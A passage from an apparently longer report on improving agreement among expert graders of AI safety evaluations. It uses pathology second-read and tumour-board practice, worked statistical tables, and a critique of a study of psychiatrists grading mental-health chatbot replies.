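Besides the first grade, several things could sway a grader in a safety evaluation. An expert who knows that a reply came from the company's newest model may expect that model to be more capable or better behaved. In an uplift trial, a grader who knows that a participant had a model's help may look harder for signs of that help. A grader who has heard that a launch depends on the results may hesitate to give a grade that could delay it.

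| Information | When the grader sees it | How to arrange this |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation, including the developer's standing instructions to the model | From the start | Attach it to every response |
| The first grade and comments | After locking a grade, if at all | Show only that a grade exists |
| Which model wrote the response | Never, if possible | Remove names and mix in replies from other models |
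| Whether a trial participant had a model's help | Never, if possible | Give all participants the same template and delete references to the assistant |
| Decision thresholds, earlier scores and the release date | After the grading ends | Have someone outside the release team brief the graders |

English screening centres use software with a blind reporting setting, which shows the second reader only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. Cooper and colleagues note that a determined reader could still find the opinion in the paper notes. For experts grading AI safety evaluations, the equivalent leak is probably a shared chat channel.

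Blinding to the model will often be incomplete because models have recognisable styles. The auditor can test the blinding by asking graders, after they lock each score, to guess which model or trial group the item came from and explain why. In a trial with 40 plans, 20 from each group, a grader guessing at random would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time, so that many correct guesses suggests that the grader could tell the groups apart. The explanations matter because correct guesses don't always indicate a flaw in the blinding. If the model really helped, plans from the group that used it will be better, and a grader may infer the group from the quality.

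None of these blinding studies involved AI graders, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. A developer could measure it by showing second readers the first grade on a random half of the responses and comparing the disagreement rates. This takes fewer responses if they are borderline. If blinded graders disagree on 30% of the responses and showing the first grade halves that rate, about 120 responses in each half give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If blinded graders disagree on only 10%, detecting a halving with the same probability takes about 430 in each half.

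### Who should read, and when?

The College of American Pathologists says the ideal second reader is independent, has at least as much expertise and experience as the first, and works in a "psychologically safe environment". A second reader with less expertise may miss what the first saw, and one who fears the consequences of contradicting a colleague may not report a mistake.

In AI grading, the auditor should assign second readers whose expertise matches the response, rather than going by seniority alone. A virologist may be no better than any other biologist at judging a plan that depends on fermentation, and a psychiatrist who treats only adults may misjudge a reply to a 14-year-old.

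An independent second reader should not report to the first grader, should not have written the item or run the session, and should not gain from a particular result. Anthropic's practice, described earlier, of having red-teamers grade the feasibility of their own scenarios does not meet the second condition. A different expert could grade those transcripts blind. In a field with a dozen qualified people, most of whom have worked together, complete independence may be impossible, but the auditor can at least record the connections and avoid pairing close colleagues.

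Second reads should come before the release decision, as argued in the previous section. The College of American Pathologists gives some practical reasons to finish them before anyone uses the result. A wrong diagnosis that enters a medical record can spread from one document to the next. A corrected report may go to a surgeon who has already handed the patient to someone else, and American patients often see their results before their doctor does.

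Scores from a safety evaluation can spread in the same way through draft system cards, slides and briefings. Graders may also be less willing to report a mistake a week before launch, when correcting it could delay the product, than before anyone has seen the average score. The developer should therefore not calculate the headline result until the second reads and any arbitration are complete.

### Ways to settle a dispute

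When two locked grades differ, the simplest remedy is a third reader. Of the 46 English centres in the trial that supplied the mammography data, 13 used a single third reader and 33 used a group of two or more. A single third reader is quick and, if working blind, gives the auditor another independent grade. But that person cannot explain to the first two readers what they overlooked.

A department can also let its most senior expert decide. Romanoff, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *Breast Pathology Review*, describe something similar at a New York hospital, where breast specialists re-read slides from other institutions. If a specialist disagreed with the original diagnosis, another pathologist at the hospital looked at the slides for confirmation. They admit that the hospital's opinion may not always have been the more accurate one. A department still needs a test set to find out whether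 its most senior expert grades better than the others.

Discussion works best when one grader noticed something another missed, like the tiny spot of invasion in the breast study. It works less well when the experts have all seen the same thing but apply different thresholds, and they may then agree only to end the meeting.

Sometimes it is best to keep both opinions. In *The role of the cellular pathologist in the cancer multidisciplinary team*, guidance for Britain's Royal College of Pathologists, Hunter, Jamieson and colleagues (2022) define a consensus meeting as one in which pathologists discuss a difficult case to reach an agreed diagnosis. They say that uncertainty may remain afterwards and that the pathologists should record it. A surgeon still has to decide whether to operate, and a developer whether to release a model, but both can do so with the experts' disagreement on record.

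### The same 200 responses under different rules

The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of graders. Suppose a batch has 10 dangerous responses and 190 safe ones. Each grader catches 70% of the dangerous responses and clears 95% of the safe ones, and the graders' errors are independent. On average, one grader working alone will catch 7 dangerous responses and wrongly flag 9.5 safe ones.

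Two graders will both miss a dangerous response 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Flagging a response if either grader calls it dangerous therefore catches 9.1 of the 10 dangerous responses. It also produces 18.5 false alarms, because a mistake by either grader is enough to flag a safe response. Requiring both graders to call a response dangerous produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangerous responses.

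| Rule | Dangerous responses found, of 10 | False alarms, of 190 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 7.0 | 9.5 | 42% |
| Either of two says dangerous | 9.1 | 18.5 | 33% |
| Both say dangerous | 4.9 | 0.5 | 91% |
| Majority of three | 7.8 | 1.4 | 85% |
| A better senior grader settles disputes | 8.7 | 0.8 | 91% |
| A perfect adjudicator settles disputes | 9.1 | 0.5 | 95% |

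The two graders will disagree on about 22 responses, 4 of them dangerous and 18 safe. Only these responses need a third reading to settle the grade by majority, since a third reading cannot change the result when the first two agree. The senior grader in the table catches 90% of dangerous responses and clears 98% of safe ones. A senior grader who is no better than the others gives the same result as an ordinary third reader.

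An adjudicator who consistently favors one grade can also turn one rule into another. If the senior expert thinks most alarms are exaggerated and always sides with "safe", a response is graded dangerous only when both graders say so, and the evaluation misses half of the dangerous responses. Always choosing the more severe grade gives the same result as the "either" rule. The auditor should check how often each adjudicator sides with the more severe grade.

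Even a perfect adjudicator finds only 9.1 dangerous responses, because both graders called the other 0.9 safe, which leaves no disagreement to settle. To find those, the auditor also has to send the adjudicator some responses that both graders called safe.

The best rule depends on the purpose. The "either" rule is sensible for a first screening, when missing a dangerous response would be the worst outcome, if someone then examines the 28 or so flagged responses more closely. Requiring both graders to agree suits tasks such as picking a few clear examples to show other people, but it is a bad way to decide whether a model is safe.

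### When graders make the same mistakes

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If half of each grader's errors are shared instead, and the rest stay independent with each grader's overall accuracy unchanged, the results are different. On average, 1.5 of the 10 dangerous responses then look safe to every grader, and 4.75 of the 190 safe ones look dangerous to every grader.

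| Rule | Errors independent: found / false alarms | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 7.0 / 9.5 | 7.0 / 9.5 | 7.0 / 9.5 |
| Either of two | 9.1 / 18.5 | 8.2 / 14.1 | 7.0 / 9.5 |
| Both | 4.9 / 0.5 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 7.0 / 9.5 |
| Majority of three | 7.8 / 1.4 | 7.8 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 9.5 |

The more errors the graders share, the more the rules perform like a single grader. When the graders share half of their errors, a majority of three still finds 7.8 dangerous responses, but its false alarms rise from 1.4 to 5.1. If they share all their errors, the developer pays for extra graders who do not improve the results.

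When the two graders share half of their errors, the audit may look better because their agreement rises from 89% to 94%. But the number of dangerous responses that both pass, and that no adjudicator will see, doubles from 0.9 to 1.8.

Graders can share errors because they trained in the same laboratory or because the rubric is misleading. Unblinded review adds more shared errors, since the second reader may repeat the first one's mistake. Hiring graders from different institutions may help, but it doesn't prevent mistakes common to the whole field. The auditor can look for shared errors by checking which items in the test set several graders got wrong in the same direction.

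### How tumour boards work

Tumour boards already let experts with different knowledge examine a case together. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice* (Kočo, Weekenstroo and colleagues, 2021) reports that most boards meet weekly and that nurses and trainee doctors usually attend alongside the specialists. *Efficacy of the multidisciplinary tumor board conference in gynecologic oncology* describes a board at a South Korean hospital whose regular members were four gynaecological cancer specialists, two radiologists, a nuclear medicine physician, two pathologists and trainees. They met for 30 minutes and called in others, such as urologists, when needed. The patient's doctor presented a diagnosis and treatment plan made before the meeting, so the researchers could see what the discussion changed.

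A pathologist prepares for a board by reviewing the report and, in some cases, the slides. Hunter and colleagues want every department to have a written procedure stating how thorough this review should be for each board. The pathologist can order further tests and issue a supplementary report if the diagnosis changes. Hunter and colleagues stress that the review is meant to give the patient an accurate and complete report, not to check colleagues' work. If important information is missing, the board should record that, and it can discuss the patient again when the information arrives.

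Several studies have counted what changes after a second review. Romanoff and colleagues reviewed 430 breast specimens from 306 patients and summarised a 2006 study of an American breast tumour board. *The Value of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings for Patients with Gastrointestinal Malignancies* (Basta, Bolle and colleagues, 2017) collected 16 studies, including a large American one from 2016. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* followed 120 patients who went to a second centre.

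| Setting | Number reviewed | Diagnosis changed | Treatment or advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist re-reading of breast slides | 430 specimens | 72 (17%) | 41 (10%) |
| Breast tumour board, 2006 | 149 patients | 43 (29%) after pathology review | 13 (9%) after pathology review |
| Gastrointestinal tumour boards, 2016 | 1,747 patients | 26.9%, including 1.9% from pathology review | 28.1% |
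| Second opinions on four cancers | 120 patients | 13 (11%), none from re-reading pathology | The same 13 |

The studies counted different things. Many of the changes in the 2006 study concerned the tumour's grade, or whether the surgeon had removed all of it, rather than whether it was cancer. The last study counted only diagnostic changes important enough to alter treatment. Across the studies that Kočo and colleagues reviewed, boards changed from 1.6% to 58% of management plans. In one, boards changed 45.5% of the plans that doctors had described as tentative and 9.6% of those described as definitive. Doctors seem to have had a fair idea of which plans needed discussion, unless the boards were reluctant to overturn a colleague who sounded sure.

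The breast specimens also support reviewing reassuring results. Specialists changed 31% of the 169 original benign diagnoses, 12 of them to malignant, compared with 7% of the original malignant diagnoses. However, patients with benign results seldom seek a second opinion, so these cases were probably more doubtful than most benign ones.

When a tumor board changes a treatment plan, the new plan may not be better. Kočo and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality in two of the 41 studies they reviewed and very low in the other 39. Twelve studies found that patients whose cases a board discussed lived longer, and three found no significant difference, but these patients may have differed from the rest because they were well enough to wait for a meeting. *The impact of tumor board on cancer care*, a review of earlier reviews, includes one on lung cancer that found only weak evidence of better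 survival and stronger evidence that boards change treatment.

### What discussion adds and what it costs

The large gastrointestinal study suggests that boards are most useful when their members bring different information. Scans and endoscopy led to far more of the diagnostic changes than pathology did. The surgeon, the radiologist and the pathologist each know something the others do not, and they combine it at the meeting. An AI panel should gain most from the same kind of mixture. For a laboratory plan, the panel might consist of a virologist, someone who has recently done the procedure by hand, and a specialist in how novices use models. Three virologists with similar careers would contribute little more information than one.

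The drawback is that board members judge less independently. Hunter and colleagues ask boards to give every member an equal voice and to value different opinions, which suggests that rank can interfere with this. The studies described here did not measure how often junior members give in to senior ones. But in the randomised trial, a written diagnosis from an unnamed specialist swayed pathologists, and an eminent colleague would probably sway them more in person.

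As a practical compromise, Kerr and colleagues suggest a blinded second read, followed by a discussion if the two readers disagree. This way, both readers grade independently before either can defer to the other, and the discussion can still bring out facts that one of them missed.

### A panel for AI grading

An equivalent panel for a batch of AI responses could work as follows.

1. Two experts grade each response blind. Each records a grade, a level of confidence and a sentence or two of reasons, and the software locks all three.
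2. The software lists every response with conflicting grades. The auditor adds a random sample of responses that both experts called safe, without telling the panel which ones they are.
3. Three to five experts who did not grade the batch read these responses and lock their own grades before the meeting.
4. A chair who has no vote runs the discussion. The least senior member speaks first and the most senior last. Someone from the developer can answer factual questions, for example about what tools the model had, and then leaves.
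5. After the discussion, each member grades the response again in private. Nobody has to agree with anyone else.
6. The auditor keeps the original grades, the panel's grades before and after discussion, and the reason for each change.

The private vote at the end borrows from the Delphi method described earlier. Comparing the panel's grades from before and after the discussion shows how the discussion changed them. The auditor can slip in a few responses from the test set, which already have reference grades. If members move towards the most senior person's opening grade on these responses whether or not it matches the reference, the panel is deferring rather than learning.

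Meetings should also be short. Hunter and colleagues cite research in which the quality of decisions fell when a board discussed more than 20 patients. The batch of 200 would produce about 22 disputes in addition to the random sample, so it needs at least two sessions. British hospitals are trying to save time by listing routine patients without discussing them if an agreed protocol covers their treatment. An AI evaluation panel could do the same when a dispute has an obvious clerical cause, such as a grader entering 3 instead of 0, as long as the record shows what happened.

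This design combines parts that pathologists have tested separately. A trial could test whether the combination improves AI grading by randomly assigning disputed test items to either the panel or a single blinded third reader. The third reader costs far less, so the panel would have to be clearly more accurate to be worth using for every dispute.

### Recording what changed

Records of second reads should let someone count the outcomes later. The *12th National Data Report* from Ireland's National Histopathology QI Programme covers 17,867 small biopsies that went through team review at cancer centres in 2024. Of these, 99.9% carried either a code for a completed review or a code for agreement. Because this figure combines the two codes, it cannot show how often the reviewer would have reached the same diagnosis independently, so it is not good evidence that disagreement was much rarer than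 in the studies above. An AI audit should use separate codes for "same grade, reached blind", "same grade, after seeing the first" and "different grade".

Each change should also have a code for its reason. A grader may have noticed something new in the response, interpreted the rubric differently, received information that was missing before, or simply been persuaded. The rubric can be rewritten if it causes many of the changes, and graders who often overlook things may need more time to read.

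Pathology departments can also audit their disagreements long afterwards. *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies* used the minutes of two English departments' discrepancy meetings to review cases from April 2022 to March 2024. Helliwell and Allen encourage pathologists to note which colleagues contributed to a diagnosis, with those colleagues' agreement and preferably in a computer-searchable form. For AI grading, records can identify experts by code number instead of name, so that auditors can trace an expert's dissents without exposing the expert to pressure.

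### Keeping the disputed items

After all this, the experts will still disagree about some responses. Dropping these would make the graders look more reliable than they are, as it would have done for the pathologists in the breast study. In the batch of 200, the two graders agree on 89% of responses, and their kappa is only 0.27 because dangerous responses are rare. If the developer drops the 22 disputed responses, agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1, even though the graders are no better at grading.

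| | All 200 responses | Disputed responses dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Responses left | 200 | 178 |
| Dangerous responses left | 10 | 5.8 |
| Agreement between the two graders | 89% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 1 |
| Dangerous responses that each grader catches | 70% | 84% |
| Safe responses that each grader clears | 95% | 99.7% |

Dropping the disputed responses also raises the graders' apparent accuracy, because the developer has removed every response on which exactly one of them was wrong. The remaining responses are those both graders got right and the few both got wrong. The model also looks safer, because dropping the disputes removes 42% of the dangerous responses but fewer than 10% of the safe ones.

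Measuring agreement after a consensus meeting also inflates it. If the panel must talk until everyone agrees, agreement will be 100% whatever the experts thought beforehand. The audit should therefore calculate agreement from the locked first grades and give any later figure separately.

The developer may remove a defective response, such as one that a software fault cut off halfway. The auditor should set the criteria for removal in advance and apply them without looking at the grades. Every other disputed response should stay in the batch with all its grades attached. If a decision cannot wait, the developer can provisionally treat a disputed response as dangerous, but the record should still show that the experts disagreed.

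## Finding out why experts disagree and improving agreement

A disputed grade shows that two experts disagree, but the right remedy depends on why. A clearer rubric will not help a grader who skipped a paragraph, and more careful reading will not settle whether a chatbot should always remind people that it is not a doctor. Most disagreements have at least one of four causes:

| Cause | Example | Sign in the grades | What may help |
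|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A grader overlooks a sentence about pills | The grader changes the grade when the item comes back | Shorter sessions, second reads |
| Unclear criteria | The rubric does not cover a certain kind of reply | Disputes cluster on one rubric line or one kind of reply | A better rubric |
| Different severity | Two graders rank replies alike, but one scores them all lower | Averages differ while the order stays similar | Shared examples, or a statistical correction |
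| Different values | One psychiatrist thinks an AI must always state its limits, and another does not | Each grader is consistent, and the dispute survives a clearer rubric | An open choice of standard, or separate results for each |

An auditor can compare the graders' averages, cross-tabulate their scores in pairs, give each of them some items twice, and interview them. The auditor needs all four checks because the causes of disagreement overlap. A grader may be severe on some factor because of what she values, and the scores alone would look the same if her severity had another cause.

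### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, came closest to giving experts who grade AI the kind of test that Elmore and colleagues gave pathologists. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 responses from four AI models. Three psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model wrote it. Two factors concerned potential harm and six concerned quality, including empathy, correctness and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response conveyed the AI's limits and the need for professional help.

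The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric and practising on other examples, but they still agreed poorly on every factor. The single-grader ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. With all scores pooled, it was 0.269, the figure used earlier to work out how many graders an item needs.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these differences are principled. They think the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, so further calibration or adjudication would only produce a false consensus. If they are right, second readers of such responses will keep finding disagreements that nobody can settle. Their published data can be used to partially check this conclusion.

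### Comparing the averages

| Average score | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| The other four quality factors | 4.21 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| The two harm factors | 4.33 | 3.95 | 4.76 |
| All eight factors | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

Grader A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%, so their disagreement was systematic. But C's severity varied by criterion. C was barely stricter than B on four of the quality factors and gave the highest harm scores of the three graders. *Rater effects*, an editorial on errors in human scoring, calls this pattern rater bias, where a grader is harsh or lenient depending on the criterion or the task.

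The paper describes its harm scale in two opposite ways, so it is unclear what C's higher scores mean. In one passage, Jafari and colleagues treat higher scores as more potential harm and infer that C saw the responses as both more dangerous and less helpful. But in the rubric in their appendix, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means no foreseeable harm. By that rubric, C thought the responses were safer than the other two did.

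The rubric is probably the better guide to which way the scale runs. The methods section also gives 5 as the best score on every factor, and the psychiatrists had the rubric on screen as they graded. If the scale ran the other way, C's average of 4.73 for severity would mean that most of the responses were potentially lethal. So C seems to have been strict about disclaimers and warmth but lenient about harm, which doesn't match the unified outlook the paper describes. An auditor can guard against this confusion by including a few clearly dangerous responses and checking that everyone scores them at the same end of the scale.

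### Cross-tabulating the scores

Grader C gave 332 of the 360 responses, or 92%, a 2 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues point out that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. The full cross-tabulation makes this less striking:

| Boundaries | C gave 2 | C gave another score |
|---|---|---|
| A gave 4 | 163 | 7 |
| A gave 3 or 5 | 169 | 21 |

When A gave some other score, C still gave a 2 in 89% of cases. C's score hardly depended on A's at all.

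Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as systematic disagreement worse than chance. A constant gap between graders can make alpha negative by itself, so this value doesn't show that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders. Suppose one grader gives four responses 3, 3, 4 and 4, and another gives them 1, 1, 2 and 2. They rank the responses identically, but the average squared gap between their scores for the same response is 4, while the average across all pairs of the eight scores is 2.86. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 / 2.86, or −0.40.

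With three graders and many items, alpha computed this way turns negative once the variance between the graders' averages is more than three times the real variance between items. On boundaries, the variance between the three averages was 0.82. The published ICC and alpha then imply a variance of about 0.10 between responses and 0.22 for everything else. The constant gaps between graders would account for about 72% of the variation, and without them the single-grader ICC would be around 0.31 instead of 0.087. This calculation is rough because it treats the scores as evenly spaced numbers. But the published ICC is itself above zero (95% interval 0.051 to 0.123), so the psychiatrists' scores did tend to rise and fall together slightly.

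An auditor can look for this pattern by reporting the consistency ICC, which ignores constant gaps between graders, next to the absolute-agreement ICC, which counts them. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reported both ICCs for AI graders. On empathy and helpfulness, the consistency ICCs were 0.73 to 0.91, but the absolute-agreement ICCs were 0.29 to 0.74.

It also helps to compare each grader's scores across factors. Grader B's empathy and boundary scores correlated at 0.90, and B's averages on all eight factors fell between 3.54 and 3.96. B may have formed one overall impression of each response and scored every factor to match (a halo effect). The correlation for C was only 0.05, but that is hard to interpret because 92% of C's boundary scores were identical.

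### Repeats and interviews

Nobody can say how many of these disagreements were slips, because each psychiatrist graded each response only once. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this. The gap is serious because the skin pathologists described earlier changed their own diagnostic class on a third of slides. Having each psychiatrist regrade even 40 responses would have given a useful estimate.

The interviews took place after the grading and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Grader A said the first question was whether a response could hurt someone. Grader B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and worried that someone might close the chat after a safe but cold reply. Grader C emphasised cultural context, and had given high boundary scores only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. C was surprised by how few did. Grader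 A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy.

This is good evidence that C applied a deliberate rule, since the rule fits the scores so well. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the disagreement, because people can give a sensible account of their scores afterwards without having followed it at the time. The researchers also used the interviews to explain patterns they had already found.

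The rubric probably caused some of the disagreement over boundaries. A response earns a 4 if it makes a "clear role statement" and recommends professional care when warranted. It earns a 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response with no disclaimer that sensibly refers the user to a doctor fits neither description. C's rule is close to the written standard for a 4, and A's is more lenient than the rubric. With a revised rubric, graders could record separately whether the response says it is from an AI, recommends care and offers a diagnosis. If the psychiatrists agreed on those three facts but still disagreed about whether a disclaimer was necessary, the remaining dispute would be about values.

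Principled graders should also be predictable. An auditor could write down each psychiatrist's rule, have another clinician apply it to new responses, and check whether the clinician's scores match the psychiatrist's own. They probably would for C's rule on boundaries, but scores based on "cultural context" might be much harder to predict.

Jafari and colleagues also report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in their own table it is slightly greater on hallucinations. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.602 points on responses about hallucinations, 0.598 on suicidal ideation, 0.566 on self-harm and 0.461 on ADHD. The difference between hallucinations and suicidal ideation is negligible. The difference between suicidal ideation and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but ten categories make 45 possible pairs, and a p-value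 like that is unremarkable if the researchers chose the pair after seeing the results. It is safer to say that the psychiatrists disagreed a lot about every category, and perhaps somewhat more about suicide and psychosis.

### Why do other panels agree?

Several other studies found much higher agreement. In *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026), ten annotators scored AI responses to students for awareness of risk, empathy and suitability for the student. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026), a study at a London council, two people graded conversations with a website assistant. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) measured emotional support, and *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) measured the safety of medical answers. The closest match to the psychiatrists' task is *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk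 Detection and Response*, the validation study mentioned earlier, in which three clinicians graded each conversation.

| Study | Graders and items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 10 annotators, 4,000 responses | ICC 0.87, alpha 0.82 |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | 3 of 6 clinicians for each of 90 conversations | Alpha 0.77 |
| Knights and colleagues | 2 graders, 118 conversations | Alpha at least 0.97 on four measures, about 0.65 on whether the assistant's messages were safe |
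| *What Users Cannot See* | 2 experts, 60 items | Weighted kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on three factors |
| *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* | 3 graders, 50 items | Kappa 0.88 for one pair, 0.47 for another |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists, 360 responses | ICC 0.269, alpha 0.147 |

Averaging does not explain the CASTLE result. Jia and colleagues do not state which form of ICC they used, and if their ICC of 0.87 were the reliability of ten annotators' average scores, the reliability of one annotator's scores would be only 0.40. But averaging does not inflate their alpha of 0.82, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.85.

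The variety of the responses explains more. An AI grader's risk scores for the CASTLE responses spanned the whole five-point scale, with a variance of about 1.0, whereas the psychiatrists gave most responses fairly high marks on most factors. If the psychiatrists had kept the same gaps and inconsistencies on boundaries but the responses had varied as much as CASTLE's, their single-grader ICC would have been roughly 0.5, far above 0.087 but still far below 0.87.

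Agreement also depends on the task. In *What Users Cannot See*, the same two experts agreed well on one factor and poorly on another, although the interval for the lowest kappa is wide (0.04 to 0.64). In the suicide study, clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, each tied to a grade. The form also included a rule on the question that divided A and C. A chatbot that fails to say it is an AI gets the middle grade for boundaries, "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". The researchers measured agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians feedback.

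Some serious disagreements remained there despite the high overall agreement. The most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between the best grade and the worst. The form may contribute to this because the most serious problem found determines the grade. A clinician who misses one failure can therefore be two grades away from a colleague who noticed it.

The last possible explanation is how the experts were selected. All six clinicians in the suicide study worked for the same company, Spring Health. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the paper's author and one clinician had a kappa of 0.88, while two independent clinicians had a kappa of 0.47. Reporting only the first kappa would have been misleading.

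The CASTLE annotators could consult a lead annotator when unsure, which may have spread the lead's view. Each received $100 for the task, but scoring 4,000 responses at one minute each would take 67 hours, so an auditor would want to see the time logs. Annotators who rush may agree because they rely on the same obvious cues, such as whether the response mentions a helpline.

Kiuchi and colleagues' counselling experts agreed about as poorly as the psychiatrists, so the psychiatrists' result is not an isolated one. But the suicide study shows that clinicians can agree quite well about such conversations if a detailed form settles the contested questions for them. Their agreement doesn't show that the form settles those questions correctly.

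### Correcting for severe graders

When graders differ mainly in severity, a statistical model can adjust for it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

P(k) is the probability that a grader gives score k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next score down. Each response has a quality, each factor has a difficulty, and each grader has a severity. The threshold describes how readily that grader uses score k. If quality minus difficulty minus threshold is 0.5, a lenient grader with a severity of −0.5 who is choosing between the two scores will pick the higher one 73% of the time, and a strict grader with a severity of 1 will pick it 38% of the time.

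Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 trained raters. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also stuck to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the AI models that had written the summaries. Researchers have also fitted a Rasch model to 36,400 safety ratings of chatbot conversations, but those raters were members of the public, and specialists may rate differently.

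The correction works only if the graders' work overlaps. If one group grades only the old model and another grades only the new one, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the graders or the models. The correction also assumes that each grader is about equally severe throughout, unless the auditor adds terms for particular factors. Grader C would not meet this assumption without such terms. The correction also measures severity relative to the other graders, so if the one severe biologist on a panel is right about a dangerous plan, it will move her score towards her colleagues' mistaken scores.

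### Written criteria and example slides

Pathologists have mostly tried to improve agreement by addressing the causes of disagreement. In 1991, Juan Rosai asked five breast experts to diagnose 17 borderline lesions by their own criteria, and there was no lesion on which all five agreed. A year later, Stuart Schnitt and colleagues had six experts use the same published criteria on 24 lesions, and all six agreed on 14 (58%). The lesions and most of the experts were different, so some of the improvement may have come from easier cases. But the increase was large, and Elmore's participants, who had no standard definitions, struggled with the same diagnostic boundaries two decades later.

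An AI rubric's written criteria should include an example on each side of every important grade boundary, with a sentence explaining the difference. A criterion such as "clearly states its limits" is much less vague when accompanied by two similar replies, one graded 3 and the other 4. These examples serve the same purpose as the calibration slides used to train pathologists. Graders can practise on a second set, and the auditor should then measure agreement on a third set that the graders have never discussed. The ReasoningShield annotators, for instance, agreed less on the real test than during practice.

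Pathologists also hold consensus conferences to revise criteria for the whole field, which can shift everyone's scores at once. Peter Albertsen and colleagues had prostate biopsies from 1990 to 1992 re-read about ten years later. The average Gleason score, a measure of how aggressive the cancer looks, rose from 5.95 to 6.8, although the tissue was the same. If AI graders meet to tighten a rubric between two model releases, the new model may look more dangerous only because the rubric changed. To check for this, the auditor should have graders rescore some of the old model's responses under the new rubric.

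### Fewer categories

Merging grades is the quickest way to raise agreement. In 2006, Omar Kujan and colleagues had four pathologists grade 68 precancerous changes in the lining of the mouth, first with the World Health Organization's multi-grade system and then as simply low-risk or high-risk. Kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.50. But weighted kappa for the original system was already 0.63, so most of the disagreements had been between neighbouring grades. The pathologists had not necessarily become better at judging the tissue.

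Merging categories can raise agreement without changing any pathologist's mind. On the atypia slide described earlier, two readers picked at random agreed 35% of the time. Merging benign and atypia into one category raises that to 69%, and merging atypia and DCIS instead raises it to 54%. The first merger would also hide which women might benefit from closer surveillance, and the second would group them with women who may need surgery.

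Merging grades makes sense when no decision depends on the difference between them. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of medical answers, found that a distinction such as "agree" versus "partially agree" added variability but nothing useful. A safety evaluation should keep any distinction that a decision depends on. If a median uplift grade of 2 triggers new safeguards, the developer could perhaps merge 0 and 1, but not 1 and 2. If a grade of 4 matters for a higher threshold, 3 and 4 must also stay separate.

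### External quality assessment

Criteria and training fade unless somebody keeps checking. In external quality assessment, a scheme sends the same cases to many pathologists, compares their answers and tells each one privately how they did. Britain's breast screening scheme has sent 12 cases, twice a year, to more than 600 pathologists. Ian Ellis and colleagues reviewed its effects in 2006 and found that agreement improved in some areas but not others:

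- Agreement on invasive cancer and straightforward benign changes was already very high.
- More detailed guidelines improved the grading of invasive tumours.
- Agreement on types of DCIS improved only when pathologists changed the classification system.
- Nothing improved agreement on atypical hyperplasia.

An auditor should expect an equally mixed result. One 90-minute session was unlikely to resolve disagreement about "boundaries", since years of feedback to hundreds of specialists did not resolve disagreement about atypia.

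In many of the British schemes, the organiser contacts a pathologist whose score is in the lowest 2.5% in two out of three rounds, and refers persistent cases to a national panel of professionals. Requiring two low scores is a sensible protection against bad luck. If 600 equally good pathologists took part, about 15 would be in the lowest 2.5% in each round, but only about one would be there in two of three given rounds. The rule would not work for a panel of ten AI graders, because one of them would always come last, so they would need a fixed standard instead.

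American rules hold people who read cervical smears to a fixed standard. Each person takes an annual ten-slide test and needs 90 points out of 100 to pass. Anyone who calls even one high-grade lesion or cancer normal loses enough points to fail. Those who fail take another ten-slide test. After a second failure, they need remedial training, and someone must re-examine their slides until they pass a 20-slide test. If they fail that too, they must stop reading smears until they complete at least 35 hours of further education and pass a retest.

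The sequence is a good model for AI grading, but the test is short. If we ignore partial credit and the extra penalty, a reader who is right on 95% of slides would fail about 9% of the time, and one who is right on 85% would pass about 54% of the time. An AI scheme should therefore combine results from several rounds before removing a grader. After a bad result, the developer should first have a colleague re-read the grader's recent work, particularly the responses the grader called safe.

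Several developers and outside evaluators could run such a scheme together by sending all their graders the same 12 responses twice a year. Mental-health replies would be easy to share. Biology would need harmless protocols with planted flaws, since nobody should circulate real weapons plans. The scheme should score graders only on items with a firm reference grade, because marking them down for disagreeing with the majority on contested items would teach them to guess the majority view.

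### Agreement without accuracy

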